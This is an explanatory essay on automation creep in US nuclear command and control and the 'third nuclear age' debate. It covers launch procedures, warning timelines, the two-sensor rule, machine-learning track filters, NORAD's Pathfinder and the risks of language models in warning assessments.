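# Automation creep in nuclear command and control, and the "third nuclear age"

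## How a nuclear launch is decided, and which machines take part

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a country's leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Much of the American and Russian equipment dates from the Cold War. Nuclear-armed states are now replacing it and giving machines more of the work that people used to do. Critics worry about automation creep, in which officials approve small increases in automation one at a time and no one decides how much there should be overall. They blame defence contractors, keen bureaucracies and rivalry between states, and say automation is hard to remove once installed. Some scholars see the change as one sign of a "third nuclear age", in which non-nuclear technologies and competition among several powers shape nuclear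 danger as much as the weapons themselves do.

### Authority, and what carries it

In the United States, only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and the order stands even if every adviser objects. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) traces this sole authority to a 1948 National Security Council paper and points out that the president does not have to consult anyone.

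"Command" means that authority. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) follows the Pentagon in separating it from the facilities, equipment, procedures and personnel that carry it to the weapons. The separation matters for any argument about automation because machines can take over most of that work without formally changing who holds the authority.

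The carrying takes a lot of equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Among them are infrared satellites, warning radars, hardened communications satellites and two kinds of aircraft that can serve as command posts if the ones on the ground are gone. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review the Biden administration gave the whole system five functions, which Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, sets out:

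- detecting a launch, warning of it and working out what kind of attack it is;
- adaptive planning, which means building or altering strike options during a crisis;
- conferencing, so that the president can talk to advisers and commanders;
- receiving and executing the president's orders;
- managing and directing the nuclear forces.

Russia's system resembles the American one. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes both as vast Cold War systems, each under a single decision-maker. China's system is much simpler and has less old hardware, so its engineers can bring in new technology faster. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. Outsiders do not know for certain whether he could order a launch by himself.

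### The always/never rule

American designers must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president properly orders their use (positive control) and never work otherwise (negative control).

The two halves conflict because a device that serves one tends to weaken the other. A coded lock on a warhead stops a thief or a rogue officer, but also a loyal crew whose code never arrives. The launch system for land-based missiles instead favours making sure an order is carried out. A squadron of 50 missiles has five launch crews of two officers each, and the missiles launch when two crews turn their keys. An enemy would have to kill or cut off four crews to prevent a launch, but Knight-Boyle notes that six of the ten officers could also refuse the order and the launch would still happen. The airborne command post involves a similar trade-off. Hays writes that if the ground centres fail,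 a senior officer aboard can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. That makes retaliation more certain, but it also increases the number of people who might start a launch.

There is also a danger that a president will give a valid order because of a false alarm, which would break neither half of the rule. The locks, codes and paired keys guard strongly against accidental or unauthorised launch, in Knight-Boyle's judgement, but the system relies on people to prevent miscalculation.

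### From detection to launch

Planners built the American system around a surprise Soviet missile attack, and a surprise Russian attack is still the best illustration of how it works. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, gives a timeline for such an attack, beginning when the Russian missiles are launched.

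**Detection.** Within about a minute of launch, infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket plumes and pass the data to warning centres. The two most important are NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, and United States Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces and for NC3. Software processes the signals and automatically raises an alert when they cross a preset threshold. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain detect the missiles about ten minutes into the flight.

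**Assessment.** Warning teams must then report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that an attack is under way. Human analysts check the data and ask whether it fits the international situation. They also apply a two-sensor rule, which requires agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar.

Some invented figures show the benefit and drawback of this rule. Suppose each kind of sensor raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and misses a real attack one time in 100. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. But a real attack goes unconfirmed if either sensor misses it, which happens about one time in 50. The calculation fails if the errors share a cause. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required,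 Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) write that a training scenario caused the false alarm of 1979 and a faulty computer chip caused the one in 1980. Both faults were in the computers behind the sensors.

According to official descriptions, a warning is treated as a viable threat only if the two sensors agree. But on Blair's timeline, the president is on the line before the radars have detected anything.

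Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that staff normally start the conference call with people who can confirm what is happening, then add more senior people, and bring in the president only if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president at once. According to Blair, senior advisers do not always join the call in time, either in exercises or in real events.

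**Choice.** A military aide stays close to the president, carrying the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of pre-planned strikes. Planners simplified the book after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick decision, and one former aide likened the result to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can ask for an option that is not in the book, but planners and lawyers have to review it, so only a small change is possible in the minutes available. The president can also do nothing and wait.

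To order a launch, the president reads a code from a card called the "biscuit" to prove his or her identity to the command centre, usually the one in the Pentagon. The card does not unlock any weapons. The centre puts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles. This takes about a minute.

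To carry out a launch order, crews open a safe, compare the codes in the message with a sealed card and turn their keys. Land-based missiles can leave within two minutes of the order's arrival, submarines need about 15 minutes to launch theirs, and no missile can be recalled after launch.

The table puts Blair's minutes beside the tasks that machines already perform, drawn mainly from Saltini and colleagues.

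| Minutes after launch | What happens | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the plumes | Detect, process signals, raise the alert |
| by 4 | Warning teams report their confidence | Combine sensor data; people make the judgement |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and dial in advisers | Carry the call |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president | Display options and their estimated consequences |
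| 10–15 | Radars see the missiles; teams confirm the attack | Calculate trajectories, impact points and arrival times |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Update the picture |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and proves identity | Carry the call |
| 18–20 | The command centre sends the order | Compose the message in a pre-programmed format |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock the missiles | Load the targets that the plan specifies |
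| 22–27 | Land-based missiles fire | Run a pre-programmed firing sequence |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land | |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin to fire | |

This sequence relies mostly on machines at the start and end, and on people in the middle. The exact timings are somewhat uncertain because the real procedures are secret. Other published figures are less independent than they look, because both Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service (2024) take the two-minute launch time from Blair.

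Chambers and colleagues, who interviewed retired STRATCOM commanders and serving officials, dispute the idea of a one-way sequence from alarm to launch. In their account, the president and advisers can go back and forth between assessing the attack and weighing responses, and a launch is possible but not the default. They also consider an all-out attack on US nuclear forces the least likely of the emergencies they studied. A more probable one starts with an enemy using nuclear weapons in a regional war, where the president would have hours or days to decide.

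### Launch on warning

The rush in the schedule comes from a single option. Launch on warning means firing in response to a detected attack before the incoming warheads land. It requires, as Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, puts it, early detection, a quick presidential decision and rapid launch by commanders. (Usage varies. Some writers treat "launch under attack" as the same thing, while Hays keeps that term for firing after the first detonations.)

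The time left for judgement is what remains of the missiles' flight after everything else has taken its share:

*time to decide = flight time − time to detect, assess and brief − time to send the order and launch*

On Blair's figures, the first warheads land at minute 27. Detection, assessment and briefing take ten minutes, and another ten pass between the president's decision and the last missile leaving its silo, which leaves the president seven minutes to decide. Most published estimates of this decision time are "less than ten" minutes. A closer launch point leaves even less. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks and only a few for missiles from submarines, which may leave the president no time to decide.

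Much of the interest in automation comes from this subtraction. Software that saves a minute before or after the president's decision gives the president another minute to decide, as long as that minute isn't used for something else. But software cannot make a radar detect a missile that has not yet come into its view.

Riding out an attack means waiting to see whether warheads land before retaliating, which removes the deadline and reveals whether the alarm was false. A country can wait if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States has one, mostly because an enemy cannot find its missile submarines on patrol. Bombers can fly away from their bases given enough notice. Missiles in silos cannot be hidden or moved, so a president might feel pressed to launch them before they are destroyed. Chambers and colleagues point out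 that a president who expected to be killed, or to lose contact with the forces, might feel the same pressure even if every submarine were safe at sea.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* reports that defenders of the present posture believe US forces can survive a first attack and that nothing requires a launch on warning. Successive administrations have said that they keep the option but do not rely on it. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina thought this too reassuring, arguing in a passage quoted by Knight-Boyle that the system's structure drives a president towards launching. According to an earlier Congressional Research Service brief (2021), critics want to prevent a hasty launch so that the president has time to wait for better information.

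Chambers and colleagues would keep the option of a fast launch. They argue that an attacker who cannot count on destroying the silo missiles on the ground has less reason to try, and they rate the chance of a massive launch on a false alarm as extremely low. The disagreement is therefore more about deterrence than time, specifically whether giving up that option would tempt Russia into an attack it would otherwise never risk. The critics are right on the narrower point that the ten-minute decision is a product of policy and of silos, and that a government could choose to do without it.

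### Three kinds of software

"Software" stands behind most of the machine tasks in the table, and the word covers three different things.

Rule-based software follows instructions that programmers wrote. For example, a rule might raise an alert if a heat source is brighter than a set level and climbs along a certain path. Engineers can read the rule and trace any alert back to it. But the software can go wrong in cases that nobody foresaw. A glint of sunlight that happens to meet every condition will also set off the alarm. The preset thresholds and pre-programmed messages that Saltini and colleagues describe in existing systems are rule-based.

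In machine learning, a program gets its rule from examples instead of from a programmer. Engineers collect the examples, perhaps thousands of infrared recordings labelled "missile" or "not a missile", and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The finished program might report a 93 per cent chance that a new plume is a missile. It can detect patterns too subtle for a programmer to specify, but engineers usually cannot tell why it gave a particular answer, and it may do badly on cases unlike its examples. A real attack could be such a case, because no country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack and the examples have to come from test launches, space launches and simulations.

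A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. It produces prose rather than a number like the plume detector's. It could summarise a stack of intelligence reports for the people on the conference call, or draft three responses to an attack and compare them. A small change in the wording of a request can change the answer, and false statements read as fluently as true ones. An officer with four minutes to report can compare a doubtful radar track with the satellite data, but checking a model's summary means going back to the reports it came from.

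## What the "third nuclear age" means

### The first two ages

Writers who divide nuclear history into ages usually date the first from 1945 to the end of the Cold War. The main danger in those years was that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would escalate into an all-out nuclear exchange. Because each had a second-strike capability, neither could attack the other without inviting its own destruction. Strategists called this mutually assured destruction, and the superpowers signed arms control treaties partly to preserve it.

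The second age followed the Cold War. American officials turned their attention to smaller states such as Iraq, Iran and North Korea and, especially after September 11, 2001, to terrorists who might get a nuclear weapon. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Structure of the Second Nuclear Age* (2003) suggests that the age began earlier, perhaps with India's 1974 nuclear test. It defines the second age as the spread of nuclear weapons to countries whose reasons for wanting them had nothing to do with the superpower rivalry.

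These periods describe what people worried about most and leave out a lot. Futter (2022) concedes in *Deterrence, Disruptive Technology and Disarmament in the Third Nuclear Age* that proliferation did not start in the 1990s and that the US-Russian nuclear relationship did not disappear then.

### Futter and Zala's argument

In *Strategic non-nuclear weapons and the onset of a Third Nuclear Age* (2021), Andrew Futter, of the University of Leicester, and Benjamin Zala, then at the Australian National University, set out a detailed case for a third age and placed the world "on the cusp" of it. Strategic non-nuclear weapons are conventional, cyber, space and missile-defence systems that can threaten or blunt an opponent's nuclear forces.

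Their argument starts with a change in American thinking. During the Cold War, the United States mostly accepted that it was vulnerable to Soviet missiles. In the 1990s, many strategists refused to accept the same vulnerability to "rogue states", which they thought might be harder to deter. They wanted to supplement the older threat of punishment with deterrence by denial, which means convincing an enemy that its attack would fail. The United States therefore invested in missile defences and precision weapons, and left the 1972 treaty that had restricted missile defences.

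The next premise is that these weapons have improved and spread. Futter and Zala describe four developments:

- missile defences, which the United States, Russia, China and India have deployed or are deploying;
- conventional weapons that might destroy nuclear forces or the systems they depend on, including accurate long-range missiles, anti-submarine weapons and anti-satellite weapons;
- cyber operations that could block a launch order, blind early warning or feed it false data;
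- better sensors and data processing, increasingly with the help of AI, for finding and tracking missiles and submarines that used to be safe because they were hidden.

Futter and Zala think the combination matters more than any one of these. A defence that would stop only a small share of a whole arsenal can stop most of the missiles left after a first strike. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and its rival has 20 interceptors, each with an even chance of stopping a missile. If the country fires everything, about 90 missiles get through. But if the rival first destroys 90 of the missiles on the ground with conventional weapons, it can aim two interceptors at each of the remaining ten, and only two or three get through.

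Futter and Zala acknowledge that no country can do this yet and that it may never become feasible. Their argument depends only on governments fearing it, because governments order weapons years ahead and have to guess what their opponents will have by then. Futter and Zala quote Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, who recalled building forces to balance Soviet ones "that we believed might exist tomorrow".

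The last premise is the return of rivalry between major powers. Interceptors that the United States placed in Asia to counter North Korea may also work against Chinese missiles, or China may think they do. China and Russia can respond by building more nuclear weapons, dispersing them or keeping them on higher alert, and by acquiring non-nuclear systems of their own. Futter and Zala conclude that nuclear deployments, crisis stability and arms control will come to depend as much on non-nuclear weapons as on nuclear ones. If so, a treaty that counted only warheads would not cover much of what made each side feel unsafe.

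The link between American non-nuclear weapons and foreign nuclear build-ups is the hardest part to prove. Futter reports that Moscow and Beijing have explicitly blamed these weapons for their nuclear modernisation. But in a footnote about American programmes, he warns that a government's justification for buying a weapon is not necessarily why it bought it, since domestic factors often drive procurement too. The same caution should apply to Russia's and China's claims.

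Futter and Zala sketch four possible futures. They think the most likely is an arms race in both nuclear and non-nuclear weapons. One country might also gain a temporary advantage, or governments might agree on restraint, the outcome they prefer. The future they think least likely is one where non-nuclear weapons become the main means of deterrence and nuclear weapons lose much of their value. They do not regard the third nuclear age as inevitable. They write that ages begin as "mental constructs" and become real when governments act on them by funding weapons or leaving treaties.

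### What officials and commentators mean by it

Admiral Tony Radakin, then the head of Britain's armed forces, gave the phrase wide publicity in December 2024. In *Chief of the Defence Staff RUSI Lecture 2024*, Radakin (2024) described a first age of two blocs, a second of disarmament efforts and counter-proliferation, and a third that was just beginning. He said several dilemmas now arise at once, nuclear weapons and disruptive technology are spreading, and there is an "almost total absence" of the arrangements that used to provide security. His examples were Russian nuclear threats, China's build-up, Iran's failure to cooperate with inspectors and North Korea's missiles.

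Others use the phrase similarly. The US National Defense University's *Strategic Assessment 2025* dates a "third nuclear era" from the late 2010s and calls the emergence of three nuclear peers its most notable feature. Global Security Review's *Understanding the Third Nuclear Age* discusses why 2026 matters and lists growing arsenals, shrinking arms control and new technology. These accounts treat non-nuclear weapons as one factor among several, whereas Futter and Zala make them the defining feature.

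Current figures support much of the looser version. The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were mostly retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) puts the rise in stockpiles at roughly 130 warheads in a year. The overall total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, and they are doing so more slowly than before.

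China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025. The Pentagon believes China has put more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. It traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles, but may now have as many as 34 warheads deployed. In March 2026, President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal. Britain has raised the limit on its arsenal, and North Korea may have about 60 warheads.

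New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and SIPRI reported in June that no treaty had replaced it. Declarations under New START had been the source of official figures on what the two countries deployed, so outside analysts now have to rely more on estimates. France and Britain have also stopped publishing the size of their arsenals.

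"Three peers" is still an exaggeration if it refers to warheads. Russia and the United States together hold about 83 per cent of the usable stockpile, and China holds about 6 per cent. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either has today.

### A new period or a new label?

Tom Vaughan (2025), who teaches international security at the University of Leeds, doubts that much has changed. He points out that no country has become a nuclear power since North Korea in 2006 and that China has had nuclear weapons since 1964. He adds that most experts still think reliable defence against modern nuclear missiles is impossible, and that hypersonic missiles may make little difference because intercontinental ones are already very fast.

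The technology also has a long history. Work on missile defence goes back to the 1940s, and the earlier studies Futter cites include *Strategic conflict without nuclear weapons*, a 1983 study by Carl Builder of the RAND Corporation. Futter replies that most earlier inventions, such as quiet submarines, made retaliation more certain, while the current ones could make it less certain. This contrast is too simple, because Cold War planners also wanted weapons that could destroy the other side's nuclear forces. The new element is the prospect of destroying those forces without using a nuclear weapon, which might make a leader more willing to try.

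Having several nuclear rivals isn't new either. In 2003 the Foreign Policy Research Institute listed it first among the features of the *second* nuclear age, and explained the problem with a "truel", a duel with three players. Two opponents with secure forces are usually both better off holding their fire. With three, one can wait while the other two destroy each other and then attack the weakened survivor, so a rival's restraint no longer looks reassuring. The "two-peer challenge" to the United States that worries Radakin is the same problem with larger arsenals.

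Writers disagree on how to number the nuclear ages. Levite (2009) divided the years since 1945 into three ages of about twenty years each and discussed the possible arrival of a fourth around 2010. Laird (2025), in *The Second Nuclear Age Arrives*, applies the strategist Paul Bracken's term "Second Nuclear Age" to the present competition among the United States, Russia and China. The Pakistani scholar Zafar Nawaz Jaspal (2026), in *The Fourth Nuclear Age*, places the present in a fourth age and emphasises conventional fighting between nuclear-armed rivals and the US strike on Iran's nuclear facilities.

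The usual sequence of nuclear ages is mainly an American and Western idea. Futter and Zala admit this, and note that Russia and China never fully accepted the idea of a second age. For International Student/Young Pugwash's *The Third Nuclear Age*, researchers interviewed 30 officials and experts from 15 countries. Only five said they used the term or had heard of it. Many were unsure about the sequence of ages, but they broadly agreed that the risk of escalation had grown. Futter, Castelli and colleagues tried to widen the idea in a later book, *The Global Third Nuclear Age* (2025), by studying 20 countries. They expect conflict between groups with different visions, from "Nuclear Traditionalists" to "Activists and Protestors".

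Vaughan's more serious charge is that the label helps build support for a new arms race by presenting the danger as unprecedented and disarmament as outdated. He accuses Radakin of seeking money for nuclear weapons at the expense of welfare and healthcare. Radakin defended the cost of new submarines and warheads, but he proposed no cuts to welfare or healthcare. Futter and Zala use the label for the opposite purpose, to argue for limits on missile defences and other non-nuclear weapons.

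The end of New START and China's new silos are recent changes. The technological changes have been more gradual, with no obvious starting date. "Third nuclear age" is a reasonable name for both kinds of change together, but it explains little until someone shows how one affects the other.

### Where automation fits

In Futter and Zala's version of the third nuclear age, countries mostly use automation against an opponent's forces, with AI helping to find hidden missiles and submarines and guide the weapons that would attack them. Futter and Zala pay less attention to automation inside a country's own NC3, though they expect more AI and more complex digital systems to increase the chance of accidents and miscalculation. Futter adds that digitising command systems makes them more attractive targets for cyberattack. A leader who fears such an attack might want faster software to detect it, or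 might trust software less and want people to check more of its work.

Radakin did not mention automation in NC3, but he proposed two ways of running defence projects, "fail safe" and "safe to fail". Under the second, the armed forces would fund risky ideas and expect many to fail. He put nuclear projects under the first. That is an argument against casual experiments with nuclear systems, although it offers less protection where those systems share networks with conventional forces.

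Some of the people whom International Student/Young Pugwash interviewed were more worried, and called the possible use of AI in command and control particularly destabilising. Vaughan also considers it extremely risky, but was too sweeping in writing in August 2025 that it had yet to happen. Kristensen and Korda say machine learning now contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems. They assume it is used mainly for supporting jobs, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, rather than for targeting, launch authority or advice during a crisis.

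The claim about automation creep does not depend on whether a new nuclear age has begun. Cold War warning centres already relied on computers, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came through those computers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute similarly excluded command-and-control problems from the marks of a new age because the first nuclear age had them too. Officials could also approve one small piece of automation after another because old equipment was wearing out, even without pressure from China or hypersonic missiles.

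A third nuclear age could still speed up automation creep if governments automate because they fear losing their forces or communications in a sudden attack. Negotiating limits on the weapons that cause this fear would then make sense. Such limits would do much less to slow automation that contractors and military bureaucracies want for their own reasons.

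## What automation creep is, and how far automation has gone

### A definition and a scale

Automation creep occurs when machines take over more of a decision process in small steps, with officials approving each step separately and nobody deciding how much of the process to automate overall. "Automation" here covers any task that a machine takes over from a person, whether the machine follows fixed rules or uses machine learning.

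People also use the word more loosely. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with two former American officials, discusses where AI is "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning, which could mean any use of AI there. The strict sense is narrower because its last condition excludes deliberate choices. If a government studied its whole warning system and then chose to automate most of it, the decision might be a terrible mistake, but it wouldn't count as creep in the strict sense.

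A rough scale for measuring how much automation has grown lists the roles a machine can play between a missile launch and a country's response.

| Role | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Records heat, radar echoes or radio signals | Interpret the readings |
| Combining data | Merges readings from several sensors into one picture | Work out what the picture means |
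| Assessing | Labels an object, for example "missile, 93 per cent" | Accept or reject the label |
| Recommending | Proposes a response, or ranks several | Choose, having seen the ranking |
| Selecting | Picks a response that goes ahead unless someone objects | Object in time |
| Executing | Sends the order or fires the weapon | Nothing, unless there is a way to stop it |

In the American launch sequence, machines already do most of the work at both ends of this scale, and people do most of it in the middle. Creep in NC3 would therefore mainly involve automation spreading from combining data to assessing it and making recommendations.

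The boundaries between the roles are unclear. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 officials and experts, Jon Wolfsthal compares two displays. One is a green box labelled "missile fueling identified", and the other is a flashing red box labelled "missile launch preparation detected". The same satellite image could produce either. The red box comes close to recommending a response, although its designer might have thought they were just choosing colour and wording.

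### Three things it resembles

When top leaders deliberately delegate launch, they make a single decision about the last rows of the table. Soviet leaders made such a decision when they ordered Perimeter, a system meant to get a retaliatory order through even if an attack had killed them. Banning such systems would do nothing to stop automation creep, which can continue for years without a machine ever selecting or executing anything.

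Automation creep is a weakness in how institutions approve automation. It differs from automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Creep can leave even an officer without this bias with nothing to check the machine against. The two can also reinforce each other. Participants in the workshop worried that people lose skills as they come to rely on machines, and once nobody can do a task by hand, further automation is easy to justify.

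Plain modernisation replaces equipment but leaves people with the same tasks. In September 2025, for example, an American missile-warning squadron accepted new data-processing software for its satellites. The Space Force's Space Operations Command, which announced the change, expected it to make warning faster, more accurate and harder to hack. Computers already processed the satellite data, so the change as described removed no human task. Modernisation can still make creep possible by removing a technical obstacle, since the workshop's participants thought that much of the American system was too old to run AI at all.

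### Some hard cases

The US Air Force kept eight-inch floppy disks in one of its nuclear command networks until 2019, when it finished replacing them with solid-state memory. This upgrade wasn't automation, because the new memory stores what the old disks stored and no one's job moved to a machine. It would count as automation if the new equipment also took over a clerk's job of checking messages for errors.

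Software that filters false missile tracks is harder to classify. The Space Force article *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that personnel track more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, which works out to roughly five real events a month. Northrop Grumman has developed machine-learning software that separates real events from false alarms by comparing features such as speed, altitude and motion with those of past tracks.

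Sorting tracks is part of assessment, so automating it gives machines a larger share of that work. How much larger depends on what happens to a track that the software classes as false, and the published accounts differ. The Space Force wants to reduce the number of false events that operators see. But John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, that the system would flag a doubtful track and still show it to the operator, who would decide. Officers can disagree with the software's classification of a track only if they know the track exists.

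A language model far from any nuclear system could still do part of a nuclear warning assessment, without approval from anyone responsible for nuclear weapons. Suppose an intelligence agency buys one to summarise reports on Russian military exercises, and officials approve it as an office tool. An analyst copies two sentences of its output into a briefing. Months later an alarm sounds, and warning officers use that briefing to judge whether an attack would fit the international situation.

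Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that language models may be a more immediate danger than people realise, for roughly this reason. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and he warns that even its non-nuclear outputs can end up in nuclear planning unlabelled.

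Under the definition, the language model counts only if its output reaches the decision process. This makes the definition hard to apply at purchase, when nobody can know whether that will happen. An inventory of NC3 equipment would also miss the model, so an auditor would have to start with the officer who reports on an attack and trace each piece of information back to its origin.

### Four small steps

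Automation creep could weaken human judgement even with a human in place throughout. Suppose a warning officer has to report how confident she is that an attack is under way. After an alert, she has three sources of information: infrared tracks on one screen, radar tracks on another, and a summary of the political situation by an analyst who has seen neither screen.

1. The office that runs the satellites adds a filter that hides false infrared tracks. In tests it never hides a real missile. The officer has more time for each remaining track, but she no longer sees how much clutter there is on a given day.
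2. The office that runs the command centre merges infrared and radar data into a single track with a single confidence score. Tracking becomes more accurate. She can no longer notice that the two sensors disagree.
3. The intelligence agency has a language model write the political summary. To keep the summary relevant, engineers feed the model the merged track, and it picks out reports that have to do with a possible launch. The summary used to be a separate check on the track and now partly depends on it.
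4. The command adds a suggested confidence level. The officer can overrule it if she types in a reason.

She still makes the report, and each office could show that its change improved on what it replaced. But she now sees one source in three forms, where she used to have three separate sources.

Some arithmetic shows why this could matter. Suppose that in a false alarm each of the original sources would have wrongly supported the alarm one time in ten, independently of the others. All three would have done so one time in 1,000. Now suppose that the new chain of software wrongly supports a false alarm only one time in 200:

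*before: 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000*

*after: 1/200*

The software is 20 times more reliable than any one of the sources it replaced, but a false alarm gets through five times as often. Different figures would reverse that result. Software that was wrong one time in 5,000 would be a clear gain, and real sources are never perfectly independent. But none of the four offices had any reason to do this calculation.

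### What the United States is known to use or want

Most information on this subject is secret, and the public evidence varies in strength. A commander's statement that a system is in use is good evidence that it exists but weaker evidence that it works well. A contract shows that someone is building a system, while a request for proposals shows only what a buyer wants.

The most certain case of automation is the rule-based software used in early warning. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that warning systems use it to identify a ballistic missile's launch and trajectory, then pass the result to people to validate. Agahi (2026) likewise calls the existing systems semi-automated in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*.

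The best-documented use of machine learning close to NC3 is NORAD's Pathfinder. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, paid two companies about $3.5 million for a prototype, and the Air Force followed with a contract worth up to $100 million. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the prototype took in radar feeds, air traffic data, flight plans and weather, and worked out which readings belonged to the same object. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said in C4ISRNET's *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats it used to miss* (2021) that his staff were already using it. When they gave it data from 2015, it picked out a gyrocopter that had flown into central Washington without any single system spotting it.

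The evidence that Pathfinder saves time is weaker. Mike Brown, who then headed the Defense Innovation Unit, said operators had about 12 minutes to decide whether an attack was coming through North American airspace, and that Pathfinder had cut minutes off the work. But Colonel Ross Morrell, the officer in charge of the project, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he had no figures on whether it made the work faster. Morrell also described plans to fit the contents of eight screens onto one or two, much like the merged displays in the invented example.

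Pathfinder looks for airborne objects and is separate from missile warning, but it has some bearing on nuclear warning because bombers and cruise missiles can carry nuclear weapons. An Air Force spokesman told Janes, the defence publisher, that its output would go to senior decision-makers as well as operators. Its present status is unclear. Mishra and Reiner wrote about it in the present tense in 2025, but their source was the C4ISRNET article from four years earlier.

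Another air-defence system already makes recommendations. The Western Air Defense Sector's *WADS rolls out new cloud-based command and control system* describes software that uses machine learning and develops courses of action for leaders to choose from. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Air Force wanted to extend this software from tactical to operational use. Luke Cropsey, the general responsible, said the speed of conflict was blurring the old divisions between the tactical, operational and strategic levels. Neither account connects the recommendations to nuclear options.

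Northrop's software for filtering out false missile tracks is meant for missile warning itself. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that it would go into the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System, the satellites that watch for missile launches. In a trial on more than 100,000 past tracks, the software could have removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real one. By the Space Force's figures, that would leave operators with about 240 false alarms for each real event.

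The fact that the software discarded no real tracks in the trial is limited evidence of its reliability, because Sodders does not give the proportion of tracks that were real. If it matched the proportion in daily operations, only about 80 of the 100,000 were real, and software that missed one real missile in 50 would still get through 80 without an error about one time in five. The engineers may have included many more real tracks. A miss rate of one in 50 would hardly matter in a large attack, but it would matter for a single missile, especially a new type that was not in the training data.

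The project's funding fits the definition of creep well. The idea won $3 million in an internal Space Force contest. Anita McCorvey, whose team proposed it, said the contest let her avoid the "arduous" normal budget cycle. She wanted the software to spare operators reading and evaluation "so that all they have to do is make the final decision". The software was due to enter service by March 2025, but neither the Space Force nor Northrop appears to have announced that it did.

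In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a more ambitious system, the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), it would combine video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports, then issue alerts with confidence scores. The alerts could go to an analyst who has to act on them, to a person who supervises and can intervene, or into "automated workflows" with no person involved. The unit also wants the software to be able to control other command-and-control software directly and to produce results within five seconds of receiving data.

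In the table's terms, the request covers everything from combining data to assessing, and it leaves open automatic action further along. The published descriptions concern space and missile threats in general and do not mention nuclear command. They also describe capabilities that were still being sought, since proposals were due only on September 24. But ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) notes that a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition, so choosing to test the software might largely settle whether to buy it.

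Evidence from inside US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) is mostly about intentions. Mishra and Reiner point out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly, whereas by 2025 STRATCOM was telling Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In August 2026 its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, again listed AI among the Pentagon's additions during nuclear modernisation, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* cites job advertisements in which General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin sought AI engineers to work at STRATCOM. The article reads too much into these advertisements, which do not show whether the engineers' work has reached an operational system.

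There is also evidence that no one is rushing to automate. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, said in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They added that some projects continue, such as AI for the cybersecurity of NC3.

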